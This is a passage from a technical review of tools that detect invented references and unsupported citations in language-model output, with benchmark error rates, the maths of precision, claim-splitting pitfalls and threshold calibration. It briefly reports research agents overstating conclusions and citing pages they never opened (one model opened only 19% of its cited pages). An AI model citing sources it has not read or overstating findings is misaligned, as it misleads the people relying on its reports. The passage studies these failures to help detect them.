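5. It returns "verified", a specific fault such as "swapped authors", or an undecided verdict such as "unconfirmed".

The score in step 3 is

$$s = 0.7\,t + 0.3\,\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

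where t is the similarity of the two titles, from 0 to 1, and A and B are the two sets of authors. Suppose a reference gives the title of the well-known paper "Attention Is All You Need" as "Attention Is All You Want". With a common measure of text similarity, t is 0.88. The authors agree completely, so s is about 0.92. The program therefore finds the right paper in step 3, and can report in step 4 that the title is wrong. A checker that accepted any title with a similarity of 0.85 or more would have passed it.

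The same steps work for anything with a public register, including chemical compounds, genes and data sets. Amlodipine, a common blood-pressure drug, has the number 88150-42-9 in the CAS registry of compounds. The final 9 is a check digit. To test it, software multiplies the other digits, from right to left, by 1, 2, 3 and so on, then adds the products. The sum is 139, and its last digit matches the check digit. Only about one random number in ten passes this test, so software can reject most invented numbers without a search. But amlodipine besylate, the salt in most tablets, has its own valid number, 111470-99-6. If a model gives that number for plain amlodipine, it passes the test, and software can find the mistake only by comparing the number with the compound's name.

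Gene symbols raise the same problem. ACE and ACE2 are both real human genes involved in blood pressure, so a lookup accepts either symbol even if the model has confused them. Papers also use old gene names, so a symbol missing from the current register should count as undecided. The Gene Expression Omnibus, an archive of gene activity data, numbers its series in sequence, so an invented code may well belong to another experiment, and a checker that only tests whether the code exists would accept it.

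### How often checkers are wrong

HALLMARK is a benchmark for comparing systems on a fixed set of 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are genuine and 1,490 faulty. Nearly all the genuine ones are machine learning papers from 2021 to 2023. The faults are of 14 types, including DOIs that lead nowhere, titles with one word changed, and plausible but wholly invented papers. Kim and colleagues made most of the faulty references by altering genuine records or asking a model to invent some, and took only 108 from published papers. The results below come from the 1,119 references in their main comparison, 606 of them faulty.

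| Checker | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 0.218 | 0.043 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.906 | 0.154 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 | 0.411 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.911 | 0.702 |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 0.967 | 0.478 |
| bibtex-updater | 0.820 | 0.051 |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.990 | 0.037 |

The first five rows show independent checkers. The models judged each reference from memory, and the others looked up its DOI. GPT-5.1 caught only 45% of the references that listed another paper's authors, because spotting them requires knowing exactly who wrote each paper. The rule-based bibtex-updater caught 98.5% of them. GPT-5.1 did better on invented venues, catching all of them, while bibtex-updater caught 44% and often returned an undecided verdict, which this scoring counts as a pass.

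A model's error rates also change with its instructions and over time. On a sample of 150 references, shorter instructions cut GPT-5.1's false positive rate from 0.580 to 0.212, but the model also detected fewer faults. Claude Opus 4.7's false positive rate rose from 0.072 in May 2026 to 0.154 in September, although the model name, references and instructions were the same. A group using a model to check references would therefore have to remeasure its error rates periodically.

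### When one database has no record

Letting GPT-5.1 search Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv, with up to five searches per reference, raised its detection rate from 0.837 to 0.967. It also raised the false positive rate, the share of genuine references flagged, from 0.411 to 0.478. Kim and colleagues attribute the increase in false positives to the model's tendency to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match.

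They tested the explanation with a simple program that searched the same three databases for each title and applied fixed rules to the results. The false positive rate was 0.729 when the program flagged every reference missing from at least one database, and 0.049 when it flagged only those missing from all three.

A rough calculation shows why the gap is so large. If each of the three databases independently confirmed 65% of genuine papers, at least one would fail to confirm a given genuine paper about 73% of the time (1 − 0.65³), and all three would fail about 4% of the time (0.35³).

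The stricter rule's drawback is its detection rate of only 0.251. Like any search by title alone, it accepts a reference that has a genuine title but the wrong authors or venue. Bibtex-updater avoids most of this loss in detection by also checking whether the reference contradicts the record, as in step 4.

A failed search can look like a missing record. During the tests, Semantic Scholar rejected the researchers' access key, and OpenAlex had begun to require a key earlier in the year. A checker that treats such a failure as "not found" will wrongly flag genuine papers whenever a service is down.

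### Passing only the undecided references to a model

The best result in the table comes from a two-stage checker, or cascade. Bibtex-updater runs first and sends only the references it cannot classify to a language model, which can search for them. Of the 1,119 references, bibtex-updater classified 882 and sent 237 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which flagged 151, cleared 2 and left 84 undecided. Counting the 84 as flagged gives the detection rate of 0.990 and the false positive rate of 0.037.

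Kim and colleagues call these figures an upper bound because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark. The error types partly mirror the program's own steps, so the program may do worse on faults that its developers did not have in mind. An audit gave some evidence that the program was not just reproducing their labels. It found 52 genuine papers that they had mislabelled as faulty, and bibtex-updater had accepted 40 of them. On a separate set of 831 references, the cascade kept its detection rate of 0.990, but its false positive rate rose to 0.058.

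Another reason for caution is that, by the published counts, at least 216 of the 237 undecided references were faulty, so flagging all 237 without consulting a model would have scored almost the same. In an ordinary reference list, most undecided references would be genuine but obscure, and the model would mainly have to clear them, which the main comparison hardly tests.

In a smaller test on biomedical references from 2021 to 2023, Bibtex-updater could not reach a verdict on 71% of the 152 genuine references, because its rules for names and venues suit machine learning papers. Sonnet accepted most of these as genuine. The cascade detected 97.5% of the faulty references, but its false positive rate was 18.9%, about five times the rate in the main comparison.

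### How many flags are right

Suppose a share π of N references is invented, and a checker has detection rate d and false positive rate f. It correctly flags dπN invented references and wrongly flags f(1 − π)N genuine ones. The precision of its flags is the first number divided by the sum of both, which is Bayes' rule for this case:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

The ratio of true to false flags is therefore (d/f) × π/(1 − π). At a given prevalence, the checker with the highest d/f has the most precise flags.

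At the prevalence of 0.39% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv in August 2025, 100,000 references contain 390 invented ones, and the checkers would produce these flags:

| Checker | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 326 | 40,940 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 377 | 47,614 | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 186 | 4,981 | 3.6% |
| Cascade, main comparison | 386 | 3,686 | 9.5% |
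| Cascade, separate set | 386 | 5,777 | 6.3% |
| Cascade, biomedical references | 380 | 18,826 | 2.0% |

With database access, GPT-5.1 found 51 more invented references but also wrongly flagged almost 6,700 more genuine ones, so its precision did not change. For half of all flags to be right at this prevalence, the share of invented references a checker catches would have to be about 255 times the share of genuine references it wrongly flags. Even a checker that caught every invented reference could wrongly flag only 0.39% of genuine ones, roughly a tenth of the cascade's lowest false-flag rate.

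These precisions are approximate because the 0.39% covers only works with nonexistent titles, while HALLMARK's detection rates include other faults. For anyone who also wants to find wrong authors and venues, the prevalence is higher and a larger share of the flags will be useful. Kim and colleagues mostly assume a prevalence of 2%, at which the cascade's precision would be 35%, but they acknowledge that the true rate is uncertain.

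A checker that works well for one author can produce more false flags than a conference can easily review. An author with 50 genuine references would get about two false flags from the cascade and could settle them in a few minutes. A conference with 10,000 such submissions would have about 20,000 flags to examine, which would take about 1,000 hours at three minutes each. The automatic part would take much less time. Kim and colleagues estimate that bibtex-updater could check all 500,000 references in 42 hours with eight parallel processes.

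### Recent papers

A model working from memory has no record of papers published after its training data ends, and most of the models tested flagged unfamiliar papers as fake. GPT-5.1, whose training data ends in September 2024, wrongly flagged 76% of 300 genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, including 99% of those from 2025. It wrongly flagged 41% of the older papers in the main comparison. GPT-5.4, whose training data runs to August 2025, flagged 28% of the 2024 papers and 57% of the 2025 papers. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 7% of the 300 papers, but it may have seen some of them in training.

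Kim and colleagues gave eleven models real references to biomedical papers from 2026, and each model wrongly flagged at least 94% of them. In 89% of these false flags, the model gave the date as its reason, for example that 2026 was in the future. The published instructions did not include the current date, so adding it might prevent many of these mistakes.

They tried a different remedy, telling the models to answer "uncertain" if a paper might be newer than their training data. GPT-5.1 then stopped falsely flagging the 2024 and 2025 papers, but only because it declined to judge 94% of the references in that test. It also declined to judge 53% of the older references, which it should have been able to judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more selective. It declined to judge 49% of the newer references and 9% of the older ones, and its false positive rate on the rest fell from 18.6% to 9.7%.

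Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar can take weeks or months to list a new preprint, and a model's memory also tends to miss recent papers. A recent paper's absence from both is therefore weak evidence that it is fake. A checker should return "undecided" when it finds no record of a paper from the past few months.

### Which faults count as invented

ICLR, a large machine learning conference, ran an automatic reference checker on its 2026 submissions. According to Kim and colleagues, the organisers desk-rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations, without leaving the decision to referees. The organisers also reported a significant false positive rate. Even at the cascade's false positive rate of 0.037, about 85% of papers with 50 genuine references would receive at least one false flag if the errors were independent. The confirmation step was essential because rejecting papers on flags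 alone would have penalised mostly honest authors.

Confirming a flag also requires a rule about what counts as invented, and the conferences disagree. ICML, another machine learning conference, told its area chairs in 2026 to count a reference as invented only if nobody can find a document with a similar title. Its instructions exempt real papers cited with the wrong venue, a swapped author list or a few missing authors. ICLR's account groups nonexistent documents with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". ACL, a conference on language processing, made hallucinated references grounds for desk rejection but did not define the term.

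Which checker ranks first depends on whether inaccurate references to real papers count as faults. Four of HALLMARK's 14 error types cover such references, for instance those with the wrong venue or an incomplete author list, and they make up 27% of the faulty references in the separate set of 831. Kim and colleagues scored 20 checkers on that set with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect checker and about 0 for guessing. When all 14 types counted as faults, the cascade led with 0.941 and bibtex-updater alone scored 0.738. When flags on the four types counted as false alarms, the cascade fell to 0.668 and bibtex-updater came first with 0.688. The cascade flagged 99% of the references of these four types, and bibtex-updater flagged 60%.

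Even this division doesn't match ICML's rule. Kim and colleagues describe the other ten types as works that do not exist, but one type consists of real titles with another paper's authors, which ICML exempts, and another consists of real papers with an invented DOI. Still more flags would count as false accusations under ICML's rule.

A group cleaning up its own reference list will want to find every fault. A conference that rejects papers needs to know whether the cited work exists, which it can't learn from a single verdict of "hallucinated". The specific fault labels that bibtex-updater returns, such as "venue mismatch", are more useful to both.

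### Repairing links and references

Deep research agents often cite web pages instead of papers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents urlhealth, a small program that checks the links. It requests each page and returns "live" if the page loads. If the server replies that the page does not exist, urlhealth searches the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. It returns "dead" if the archive holds a copy and "likely hallucinated" if not. Every other outcome, such as a blocked request, is "unknown". The archive is incomplete, so urlhealth can wrongly label a real page "likely hallucinated" if the archive never captured it.

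Rao and colleagues gave three models access to urlhealth and let them correct their own links while answering 435 questions. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links were likely hallucinated, which seems inconsistent with the 0.6% figure. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used urlhealth but kept proposing links that the program had already rejected, and 7.5% of its final links were still bad.

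The status of between 10% and 20% of the links remained unknown. Rao and colleagues opened 600 of these in a real browser and found that 89% were live or blocked but accessible. Deleting every link that software cannot open would therefore remove mostly good sources. Many of the blocked pages belong to academic publishers.

When a model repairs a reference by replacing a dead link, it can choose any page that loads, which lowers the count of broken links even if the new page doesn't support the sentence that cites it. If a real paper is cited with the wrong year or venue, it is safer to copy the correct details from the database record. An invented reference has no record to copy, so someone has to find a source for the claim or remove it.

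## Checking whether a source supports a claim

A reference can match its database record in every field and still not support the sentence that cites it. Checking for support requires comparing the sentence with the text of the source, which software can attempt in six steps. It splits a model's output into individual claims, restores context that the splitting removed, finds evidence, scores each claim against that evidence, combines the scores, and flags or repairs whatever failed. Language models do much of this work, and each step can introduce errors.

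### One sentence, step by step

Suppose the blood-pressure group's summary says, "In hypertensive rats, 10 mg/kg a day of the drug lowered blood pressure and may have slowed kidney scarring." The cited paper reports that blood pressure fell at this dose. It also reports less scarring, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The sentence makes two claims, and a checker that scores it as a whole may pass it on evidence for only one. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring error. To avoid it, a model first splits the sentence into separate claims. A careless split gives "The drug lowered blood pressure" and "The drug slowed kidney scarring". The first claim omits the species and the dose, so a trial in people at another dose would support it. The second omits "may have" and so claims more than the paper establishes. A strict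 checker will flag it, even though the original sentence was accurate.

Splitting a claim too finely can also make a misleading claim look supported. Suppose the paper had tested 10 and 30 mg/kg and found less scarring only at 30. "The rats received 10 mg/kg" and "scarring slowed" would each be supported, but a sentence joining them would be misleading. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) proposes keeping the pieces as a scaffold but scoring the evidence against the full claim.

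Many systems use a second model call to restore context lost when text is split into claims, typically by replacing pronouns and partial names with full names. This replaces "it" with the drug's name but doesn't restore a missing dose. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 split claims by hand and found one that misstated the original text and 13 that could not be understood alone. Those claims came from general-knowledge answers, which probably contain fewer doses and hedges than a paper's results section.

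The splitting model can also replace a claim with information from its training data. If the summary wrongly gives 100 mg/kg and the usual dose in the training data is 10 mg/kg, the model may write 10 in the split claim. The checker then passes a number that the summary never contained. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes this kind of failure but does not measure how much it distorts scores. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) avoids it by having the model copy claims word for word. Copying leaves the pronouns in, though, and a model that rewrites them could also change the dose. A simple program can at least test whether every number and unit in a split claim also appears in the original sentence.

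To check a citation, the software needs only the cited source. Checking whether any source supports a claim requires a wider search, and the software may accept a correct claim that has the wrong citation.

The scorer then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or neither. A passage reporting more scarring would contradict the scarring claim, and a passage about heart rate would neither support nor contradict it. People and models often disagree about whether a text contradicts a claim or just fails to mention it, because the difference is often unclear. *LLMpedia* (2026) compared a model judge's labels with an expert's and found that they agreed least on "refuted" for this reason.

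Finally, the software combines the verdicts. Under a strict rule, a sentence passes only if every claim in it passes, which makes false alarms more frequent. If a checker wrongly flags 10% of good claims and its errors are independent, it will flag 34% of good sentences with four claims (1 − 0.9⁴).

### Three kinds of scorer

An entailment model is a small network trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. It returns a probability for each label. DeBERTa-NLI, a common choice, takes little compute to run, but it was trained mostly on general rather than scientific text.

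Attribution models are trained to check whether a passage supports the statement that cites it. One such model, AttrScore-3B, has three billion parameters and is small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

The third option is to give a large general model the claim, the passage and written instructions, which can include rules such as "treat a missing dose as unsupported". The model can process a whole paper at once, but each check costs more, and the instructions affect the error rates, as they did in reference checking.

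Small scorers can process only a limited amount of text, so software has to split the source into overlapping windows, score the claim against each one, and keep the best score. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, used windows of 600 characters, about 100 words. They warn that checking only the start of a passage makes the share of unsupported claims look several times larger than it is.

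Windows, like retrieved passages, can separate a result from its conditions. Papers often give the species and dose in the methods and the effect in the results, so no single window supports the whole claim about the rats. Ma notes that authors may also acknowledge a limitation in one paragraph without repeating it beside the claims it qualifies.

### FactReasoner: from several passages to one probability

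IBM Research designed FactReasoner for cases where passages disagree. NASA IMPACT's *Guardrails* lists it among the components for NASA's scientific agents, where it is meant to find unsupported statements before they reach the user. *Guardrails* gives no error rates for it.

*FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. The first splits the answer into claims, the second replaces pronouns and partial names, and the third retrieves passages for each claim. In the fourth, a model labels whether a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither, and gives a probability for that label. The software then combines all the labels in a probabilistic model.

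Each claim starts with a probability of 0.5, and each passage with a probability r of being true, which Marinescu and colleagues set at 0.99. For a single claim, their weights reduce to a simple rule. Every supporting passage multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

$$L = \frac{p}{r(1-p) + (1-r)p}$$

and every contradicting passage divides the odds by its own L. In their example, one passage supports a claim with p = 0.8, so L is about 3.9. Another contradicts it with p = 0.9, so L is about 8.3. The odds are 3.9/8.3, or 0.47, which corresponds to a probability of 0.32, and FactReasoner treats the claim as probably false.

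They then add a third passage that contradicts the second but has no bearing on the claim. This makes the second passage less credible and raises the claim's probability to 0.59. The size of the increase depends heavily on the model's confidence in the new contradiction. With the same weights, the model has to give the contradiction a probability of about 0.985 for the claim to reach 0.59. A probability of 0.9 would raise the claim only to 0.41.

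The method also treats repetition as independent evidence. Two passages that each support a claim with p = 0.8 raise the claim's probability to 0.94, even if the second paper only repeats the first. The fullest version of FactReasoner can mark two passages as equivalent, but that hardly changes the result, because the method already assumes that both are almost certainly true.

Marinescu and colleagues tested FactReasoner on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, with about 31 claims in each labelled by people. They measured accuracy with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a checker accepts unsupported claims or rejects supported ones. FactReasoner reached 0.83 with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, but only 0.53 with a small entailment model. The best of three methods that simply ask a model for a verdict reached 0.73.

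This lead may come from comparing each claim with more passages rather than from the probability model. The version that scored 0.83 compares every claim with all the passages retrieved for the whole answer. A simpler version with the same probability model compares each claim only with its own passages, as the competing methods do, and it scored 0.71. Adding relations between passages, the feature that handles conflicts in the sources, did not improve the score.

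Comparing everything with everything also takes many model calls. With 31 claims and three passages each, there are up to 93 passages. Asking for one verdict per claim takes 31 calls, while the version that scored 0.83 takes up to 2,883 and the fullest version takes more than 11,000. These results also don't show how well FactReasoner would do on scientific papers. Papers are harder to interpret than biographies, and assuming a 0.99 chance that a passage is true seems too generous for them.

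### Five checkers, one set of answers

Goo and colleagues examined how much the measured quality of citations depends on the checker. They had four open models answer scientific questions in three set-ups, two of them modelled on OpenScholar and PaperQA2, and ran five checkers on the same answers. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%.

They also tested the checkers on 208 claim-source pairs from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims that people have labelled. The source supports the claim in 137 pairs and refutes it in 71. Detection here means flagging a refuted claim.

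| Checker | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| OpenScholar's citation check | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| RAGAS | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 0.97 | 0.75 |

RAGAS is a toolkit for evaluating retrieval systems. Goo and colleagues chose AttrScore's instructions using these same 208 pairs, which may have inflated its results on them. On 802 other pairs, AttrScore had a detection rate of 0.48 and a false positive rate of 0.06.

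They attribute much of the rise from 3% to 18% to strict checkers rejecting good citations, which is plausible. But the SciFact rates do not carry over to the generated answers. DeBERTa wrongly flagged 75% of good citations on SciFact. At that rate it would have flagged most of the citations in the generated answers, but it flagged only 18% in a sample of 300. Generated sentences may stay closer to the wording of their sources than SciFact's claims do. Without human labels for the generated answers, nobody can tell which of the five figures is most accurate.

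On that sample of 300, Goo and colleagues measured how well three of the checkers agreed on what to flag. If two checkers both flag a citations, and b and c are the numbers that only one of them flags, the measure is

$$\frac{2a}{2a + b + c}$$

The agreement scores for the three pairs of checkers were between 0.27 and 0.30. The published rates imply that AttrScore flagged 13 citations and GPT-4o flagged 20, with only 5 in common. DeBERTa flagged 53, including 9 of AttrScore's 13. DeBERTa and AttrScore score only 0.27, but their lists differ so much in length that the score could not have exceeded 0.39 even if DeBERTa had flagged all 13. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from differences in strictness. AttrScore and GPT-4o flagged similar numbers of citations, so their disagreement is more about which citations are bad.

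Strictness is adjustable when a checker gives a score instead of a bare yes or no. Lowering the score that a citation needs to pass reduces both the detection rate and the false positive rate. AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa all give scores, and Goo and colleagues compared them at matched detection rates. The differences in the table then largely disappeared. The chance that a randomly chosen supported pair scores higher than a randomly chosen refuted pair was 0.88 for AttrScore, 0.87 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for DeBERTa. With only 71 refuted pairs, the test could have missed a moderate difference, but it gives no reason to pay for the larger model. (Goo and colleagues also propose a way to set the passing score with a statistical guarantee.)

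### Newer models as judges

GPT-4o's results are weak evidence about current judges. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer judges on 624 claim-source pairs from a report on general topics, in which they had planted errors. On factual support, F1 ranged from 0.65 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6, which cost about 49 times as much per verdict. The uncertainty ranges of all eight overlapped. Judges with similar F1 differed in whether they tended to accept bad citations or reject good ones.

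The correct labels in that test were based on the verdicts of six models, which a human reviewer then checked. The models disagreed about factual support in 115 cases, and the reviewer decided those. Individual models matched the reviewer's decision in only 43 to 67% of these cases.

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports better results. Gemini 3 Flash missed none of 46 claims that one annotator labeled unsupported, and GPT-5.2 missed one, with few false alarms. A second annotator was more lenient and accepted 12 claims that GPT-5.2 flagged. The samples contained equal numbers of claims that Gemini had passed and flagged, but passes usually far outnumber flags in ordinary output. Even a small error rate among the passes could then mean that Gemini misses a large share of the unsupported claims.

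Many citations support a claim only in part. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) had models back up clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. In one set of results, GPT-5-mini judged that the quotations fully supported 39% of Claude Opus 5's claims and at least partly supported 99.5%. The unsupported share is therefore 61% or 0.5%, depending on whether partial support counts as support. A published rate means little without the name of the checker and its rule for partial support.

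A correct verdict can also rest on poor reasoning. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B all recognised most of one group of scientific claims as incorrect, but GPT-5's reasoning matched that of human fact-checkers in 64.7% of cases, Claude's in 27.8% and Qwen's in 11.8%. A model's explanation could easily mislead a person who uses it to decide what to correct.

### Repairing what fails

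Sometimes a flagged claim is correct and only its citation is wrong. Re-attribution means keeping the claim and searching the passages already retrieved for one that supports it better. In the procedure that Goo and colleagues propose, software ranks the other passages and the checker tests the top-ranked one. If that passage passes, it replaces the one originally cited. Otherwise, the claim stays flagged for a person to review.

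In one example, a model wrote that certain attacks help identify leaks of sensitive information. The passage it cited said only that word embeddings, a way of representing words as numbers, may be trained on sensitive data. The software found a passage describing how researchers use such attacks to measure leaks and moved the citation to it.

BM25 is a decades-old formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the claim, giving rare words more weight. In a test on 1,375 questions about research papers, for which people had marked the supporting passage, BM25 ranked that passage first 69% of the time, against 3% for a random choice. The best language model did so 76% of the time, and two others only 51 to 52%.

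Keyword ranking (BM25) does well here because each question has only about 30 candidate passages and answers often reuse the words of their source. BM25 equalled the best model on the half of the questions where the answer and source shared the most words. It was right 30% of the time on the quarter where they shared the fewest, compared with 53% for the model.

BM25 cannot distinguish support from contradiction, since a passage that refutes a claim uses much the same words as one that supports it. The procedure relies on the checker, AttrScore, to detect contradictions, but at its normal setting AttrScore accepts about half of all refuted claims. Re-attribution could therefore replace an irrelevant citation with one that contradicts the sentence. It also helps less often in practice than these tests suggest, because Goo and colleagues found that for most of the genuinely bad citations in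 the generated answers, none of the retrieved passages supported the claim.

Rewriting the claim is riskier because it changes the text. *FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) gave a model the claims that FactReasoner had rejected, along with the evidence against them, and asked it to correct the answer. The estimated share of supported claims rose by 0.21 on average on the main test set, but FactReasoner both guided the corrections and produced the estimate. People who reviewed 30 corrected answers judged that the corrections fixed 67.4% of the wrong claims but failed to preserve 27.7% of the correct ones. The answers averaged 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 correct ones, so each correction fixed about 1.6 wrong claims and lost about 1.2 correct ones on average.

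*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) compared deletion, rewriting and re-attribution on research briefs written by a small model running on a laptop. Each method raised the share of supported claims from 44% to between 66% and 69%. But coverage, the share of the papers a brief should have cited that it did cite, fell from 39% to between 27% and 30%. In a separate test with longer briefs, showing the model 1,500 characters of each source before it wrote, instead of 400, raised support from 45% to 58% and left coverage almost unchanged.

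Chaganti scored more than 9,000 claims with two checkers. One rated 51% of the claims as supported and the other 52%, but they disagreed on a quarter of the claims. Checkers with similar overall rates may therefore flag quite different sentences for a reviewer.

### Errors that claim-by-claim checks miss

The sentence about the rats would still pass if the cited study had used six animals and no control group. Goo and colleagues compared support with truth on 843 biomedical questions whose correct answer was yes or no. Their checker's verdicts matched the correct answers barely more often than chance. FactReasoner lets users lower the starting probability of a less reliable source, but someone has to decide how reliable each paper is.

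Some conclusions rest on several papers. Suppose one study finds that a drug slows scarring in rats and another finds no such effect in dogs. Only the two studies together support the claim that the effect differs between species, so a checker that tests one passage at a time will probably flag it as unsupported. FactReasoner has the same limitation, because each of its links joins a claim to a single passage.

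Firm conclusions drawn from mixed findings are probably more common, and a checker passes them if one paper supports them. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this problem "smoothing" in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. To measure it, they extract a report's main conclusions. One model collects supporting evidence from all the cited documents, and another looks for evidence that limits or contradicts each conclusion. A judge then compares the conclusion with all this evidence and scores it from 1 (faithful) to 5, where 3 or more means materially overstated.

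On 65 research questions, 27% of the conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The exact shares depend on the judge, and the second model can find some reservation in almost any paper, but these factors are less likely to explain the large differences between systems. Part of the cause may be that agents do not read what they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model related to Sol, opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

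The scorers described here often miss evidence in figures and tables. They all compare text with text, so they cannot use a curve showing how blood pressure fell over eight weeks unless the caption states the result. A table preserved as text may still fall outside the part of the page that the software reads. FactReasoner, for example, takes at most 4,000 characters from each page.

Checking each claim in a summary against its source does not detect omissions. If a summary reports a fall in rats' blood pressure but leaves out that the same rats lost kidney function, every sentence in it can still pass. The usual score, the share of claims that are supported, even rewards leaving out doubtful claims. Marinescu and colleagues therefore also report a measure that penalises answers with fewer supported claims than a typical answer, but it gives every claim equal weight, regardless of importance.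 Carnerero-Cano and colleagues come closer to measuring omissions with a comprehensiveness score, which divides the number of claims an answer covers by that number plus the number of claims it should have covered but did not. The missing claims still have to be listed, and a list drawn from retrieved passages will leave out findings from papers that the search missed.

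## Bounding the errors of an imperfect checker

Many checkers return a score, and someone has to decide how low it must be before a person reviews the claim. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of such claims are right, and a threshold picked by eye has an unknown error rate. Split-conformal calibration sets the threshold from human-labeled examples so that the checker catches a chosen share of the errors on average. It works with any score, including scores computed without a source to compare the claim against.

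### Confidence scores without a source

The easiest score to obtain is stated confidence, which means asking the model how sure it is. In a variant called P(True), the prompt contains the model's own answer and a question about whether it is true or false, and the score is the probability the model assigns to "true".

Another option is to ask a model the same question several times. The model picks its words partly at random, so its answers vary, and they tend to vary more when it has learned little about the subject. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, had GPT-4 write five more answers to each question and scored each claim by how many of those answers contained it.

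Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this agreement into a measure of uncertainty. Their software samples about ten answers and groups them by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. If p_c is the share of answers with meaning c, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

One of their questions asks for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The right answer is the mutant protein KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes names a different mutant, G12D. If seven of ten answers are G12C and three are G12D, the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 (ln 10) if all ten differed. A fuller version weights the answers by the probabilities the model assigned them, but it performs about the same.

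Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" don't count as disagreement. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues found that it scored a random correct answer better than a random wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy without grouping and 70% for P(True). The grouping can be too fine. In one case it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and so treated a correct answer as doubtful.

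Longer texts need an extra step because a second draft of a paragraph may cover different facts. For each claim, a model writes questions that the claim would answer, and the original model answers each question three more times. With two questions per claim, a summary containing 40 claims would need 240 extra answers. To reduce this computation, *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a more efficient way to estimate the entropy.

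### Errors that a model repeats

If a model has wrongly learned that sotorasib targets G12D, all ten answers will name G12D. Semantic entropy is then 0, self-checking finds the claim in every repeated answer, and the model will probably state high confidence as well. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not help with systematic errors. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) notes that semantic entropy and self-checking depend only on the model's own distribution of outputs, so they have no outside information that could show whether a consistent answer is true.

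Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the effect. They called an error self-consistent if the model gave the same wrong answer in its main response and in 15 random repeats. The table shows how often each score ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Each range covers four models and two question sets, and a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

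| Score | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition, since entropy is near zero when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. P(True) does not count repeats, so its decline is more informative. It still does somewhat better than guessing, so asking the model whether an answer is true catches some of these errors.

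Tan and colleagues also found that larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones. Those models date from 2024, so the pattern may not hold for current ones. If it does, these scores will miss a growing share of the errors that remain. Using a different model may help, because it often makes different mistakes. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

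### Setting the threshold from labelled errors

Goo and colleagues apply split-conformal calibration to AttrScore, the small attribution model that they chose as their checker. Its score estimates the probability that a passage supports a claim, so a low score is suspicious. They take n citations that people have labelled as unsupported, score each one, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. They then choose α, the share of unsupported citations that they are willing to miss, and compute

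$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The k-th score in the sorted list becomes the threshold, and the software flags every citation that scores at or below it. On average, this rule catches at least a share 1 − α of new unsupported citations.

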